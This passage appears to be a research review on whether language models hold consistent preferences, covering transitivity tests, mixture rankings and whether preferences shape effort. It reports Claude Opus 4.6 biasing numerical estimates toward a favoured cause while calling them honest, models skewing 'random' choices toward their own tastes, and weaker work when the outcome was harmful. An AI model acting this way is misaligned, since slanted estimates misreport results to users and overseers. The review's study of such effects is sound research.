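This doesn't quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets the noise differ between items. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.1 for x and y and 3.9 for z. Then x beats y 99% of the time and y beats z 69% of the time, but x beats z only 84% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the averages never change. But noise of this kind can't make majority choices form a cycle, and some majority choices did. When GPT-OSS 20B had to sacrifice someone, it chose a male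 athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, each with its own noise. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved predictions most for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Human answers to the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. The most common one, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives.

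The mixture doesn't account for all the inconsistency. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had essentially one ranking. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, even though its choices there had failed the test for a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings are real.

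Wasson and colleagues reached a less favourable result for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, including physical harm, fairness and loyalty, which make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of example sentences and presented each pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices and the five models produced 60. They applied three tests to each set:

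| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces all the probabilities | 13 |

The first result is better than it looks, because only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking if the more likely answer for each pair were random. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

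A set of answers can pass the first test and fail the third. If a model always chooses x over y and y over z but chooses x over z only half the time, a single ranking still roughly predicts its answers. No mixture of rankings can produce those probabilities, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of presentation changed either the ranking or, where the choices did not form a ranking, the way they failed to. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second least bad after it.

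### How averaging can create a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test. Their averaged rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. The fourth, Gemini, had not passed the mixture test in any individual set.

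A small example shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing B over C | Chance of choosing A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 80% | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Both sets are circular, and neither fits a mixture of rankings, but their average passes both tests.

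Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact. One could object that averaging over both orders removes a bias unrelated to morality. The four models' agreement probably does reflect the content of the sentences, since they would be unlikely to agree by accident. But human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more serious than the examples of disloyalty in every set, so the models may have been responding to how serious each example was. Either way, the average describes a tendency across many questions and is a poor guide to a model's answer to any one of them.

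This helps to explain why the two studies disagree about mixtures, though they also differ in other ways:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters | Five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 |
| How they answered | Repeated answers, after reasoning where the model reasons | Probabilities of the first token, with reasoning off |
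| Data used to fit or test mixtures | Combined over four wordings and both orders | Separate for each order and set of sentences |
| What counts as success | Predicting new choices better than one ranking does | Fitting every probability exactly |

A mixture of rankings can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Combining the data also makes a mixture more likely to fit, as it did when Wasson and colleagues averaged theirs. Chawla and colleagues separated the wordings and orders when they tested for a single ranking, but not when they fitted the mixtures. Fitting the mixtures separately for each wording and order would show whether the models switch between rankings when the question stays exactly the same.

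The use of first tokens limits what Wasson and colleagues can conclude. They measured the probabilities that a model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token (a word or part of a word). This avoids sampling error, but it measures the answer before any reasoning, and reasoning might have made the choices more consistent. It also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, for which these probabilities aren't available. Reasoning is unlikely to remove every inconsistency, since several of the open-weight models reasoned before answering and still failed the test for a single ranking.

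### Prices, menus and treats

Some tests keep the options the same and change the question, as the preference reversal experiments did with people. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models. For flights, apartments and hotels, they asked how much the person would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good to the person as another.

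Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If the first costs $350 and the second $280, the first is a better deal by $30, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good a deal. If the model's answer is $80 instead, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind even after averaging many answers to each question, so random noise doesn't explain them. The answers are estimates of somebody else's preferences, but the result matters for any assistant that shops on a user's behalf.

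Models' preferences are more coherent when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was risk-averse, some much more than others. But changing the order of the options, or adding a clearly worse third option, changed how strongly the models favoured one investment over another. This affected their choices only when two investments were close in value.

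Buchanan and Foster also show that every language model is, in one sense, a random utility model. It scores each possible next token and chooses one by the Boltzmann rule, with the scores as utilities and β equal to 1 divided by the temperature setting. This doesn't imply that the model has stable preferences, because the equivalence holds separately for each question. Rewording a question might change the scores completely, so only experiments can show whether they stay the same.

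*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether the description of a purchase affects which product a model chooses. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. The effect was largest when the prompt called the purchase a special treat, and smallest when it mentioned paying with a gift card. The first effect may be sensible, since someone who wants a treat has a good reason to buy the better product. It is harder to see why the gift card should matter, though it affects people's choices too.

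### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

A model might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting certain policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, most of the rankings were sensible, such as elephants above cockroaches, but models also valued atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

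The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt said that the work was an entry in a competition, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what was at stake. The researchers made similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

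| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | Not told to | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility had no effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than no reward.

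Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings from choice tasks aren't evidence of incentives. The last row of the table complicates this a little, because the models did worse work for harmful causes. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this may be a partial refusal rather than a weighing of outcomes. But it still shows that the quality of a model's work can depend on what the work will be used for.

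In other tasks, models' values do affect their output. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one case, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41 and finally 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the figures as honest.

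Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

The two studies are compatible. In the giraffe task, the model's number determines where the money goes, while in the writing task the model has to write something better to raise its chance of winning. The contrast between a good cause and a bad one is also bigger than the contrast between saving one group of people and saving another. Betley and colleagues also included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Zhou and Ackerman left out the strongest models because of the cost. Nobody has yet run the writing test on those models, so we can't tell how much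 of the difference in results is due to the task.

An earlier study by Slama, Souly and colleagues, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), fits this pattern. It looked for effects of preferences without telling models to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and when they refused requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Preferences can also seem weaker in one setting than in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave much more weight to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games.

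### Rankings, motives and values

If a preference is a pattern of choice, the models in the writing test have preferences, since their choices between outcomes are highly predictable. If a preference is an overall judgement, the models might still have preferences, because judging one outcome better doesn't require working harder for it. A strict functionalist, who requires the same state to guide choice, advice and effort, would say the test found no such state.

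Even on a strict functionalist view, unchanged effort may not show that a model lacks a preference. A translator may admire one charity more than another but work equally well for both because she thinks she owes them the same service. Her preference might show in where she gives her own money. Sen's distinction between preference and commitment allows for people like her, and training a model to help every user might produce similar behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman didn't give the task to people, so we don't know how much a preferred cause would improve human writing.

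Inconsistent choices are also weak evidence that a model has no values. City populations are a useful comparison because we know the right answers. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population. Denver was third in two of them, almost level with New York, and 41st in the main one. It is more sensible to conclude that the model's information about Denver is unreliable than that it has no information about the sizes of cities. A model's moral choices might be inconsistent for a similar reason. Wasson and colleagues found that physical harm ranked first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that fitted a ranking, which suggests some stable concern even though the rest of the order kept changing.

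A perfectly transitive ranking also does not establish that a model has values. A program that always picked the longer sentence as morally worse would pass every test of transitivity, even though its ranking would have nothing to do with morality. To find out whether a ranking guides behaviour, researchers could change it and see what else changes. Buchanan and Foster have already taken the first step by training a model to have a chosen attitude to risk in its investments. If a model trained to take more investment risk also recommended riskier medical treatments or made bolder plans, that would be evidence that the training had changed a general preference. If only its investments changed, the training would have changed little more than its answers to one kind of question.
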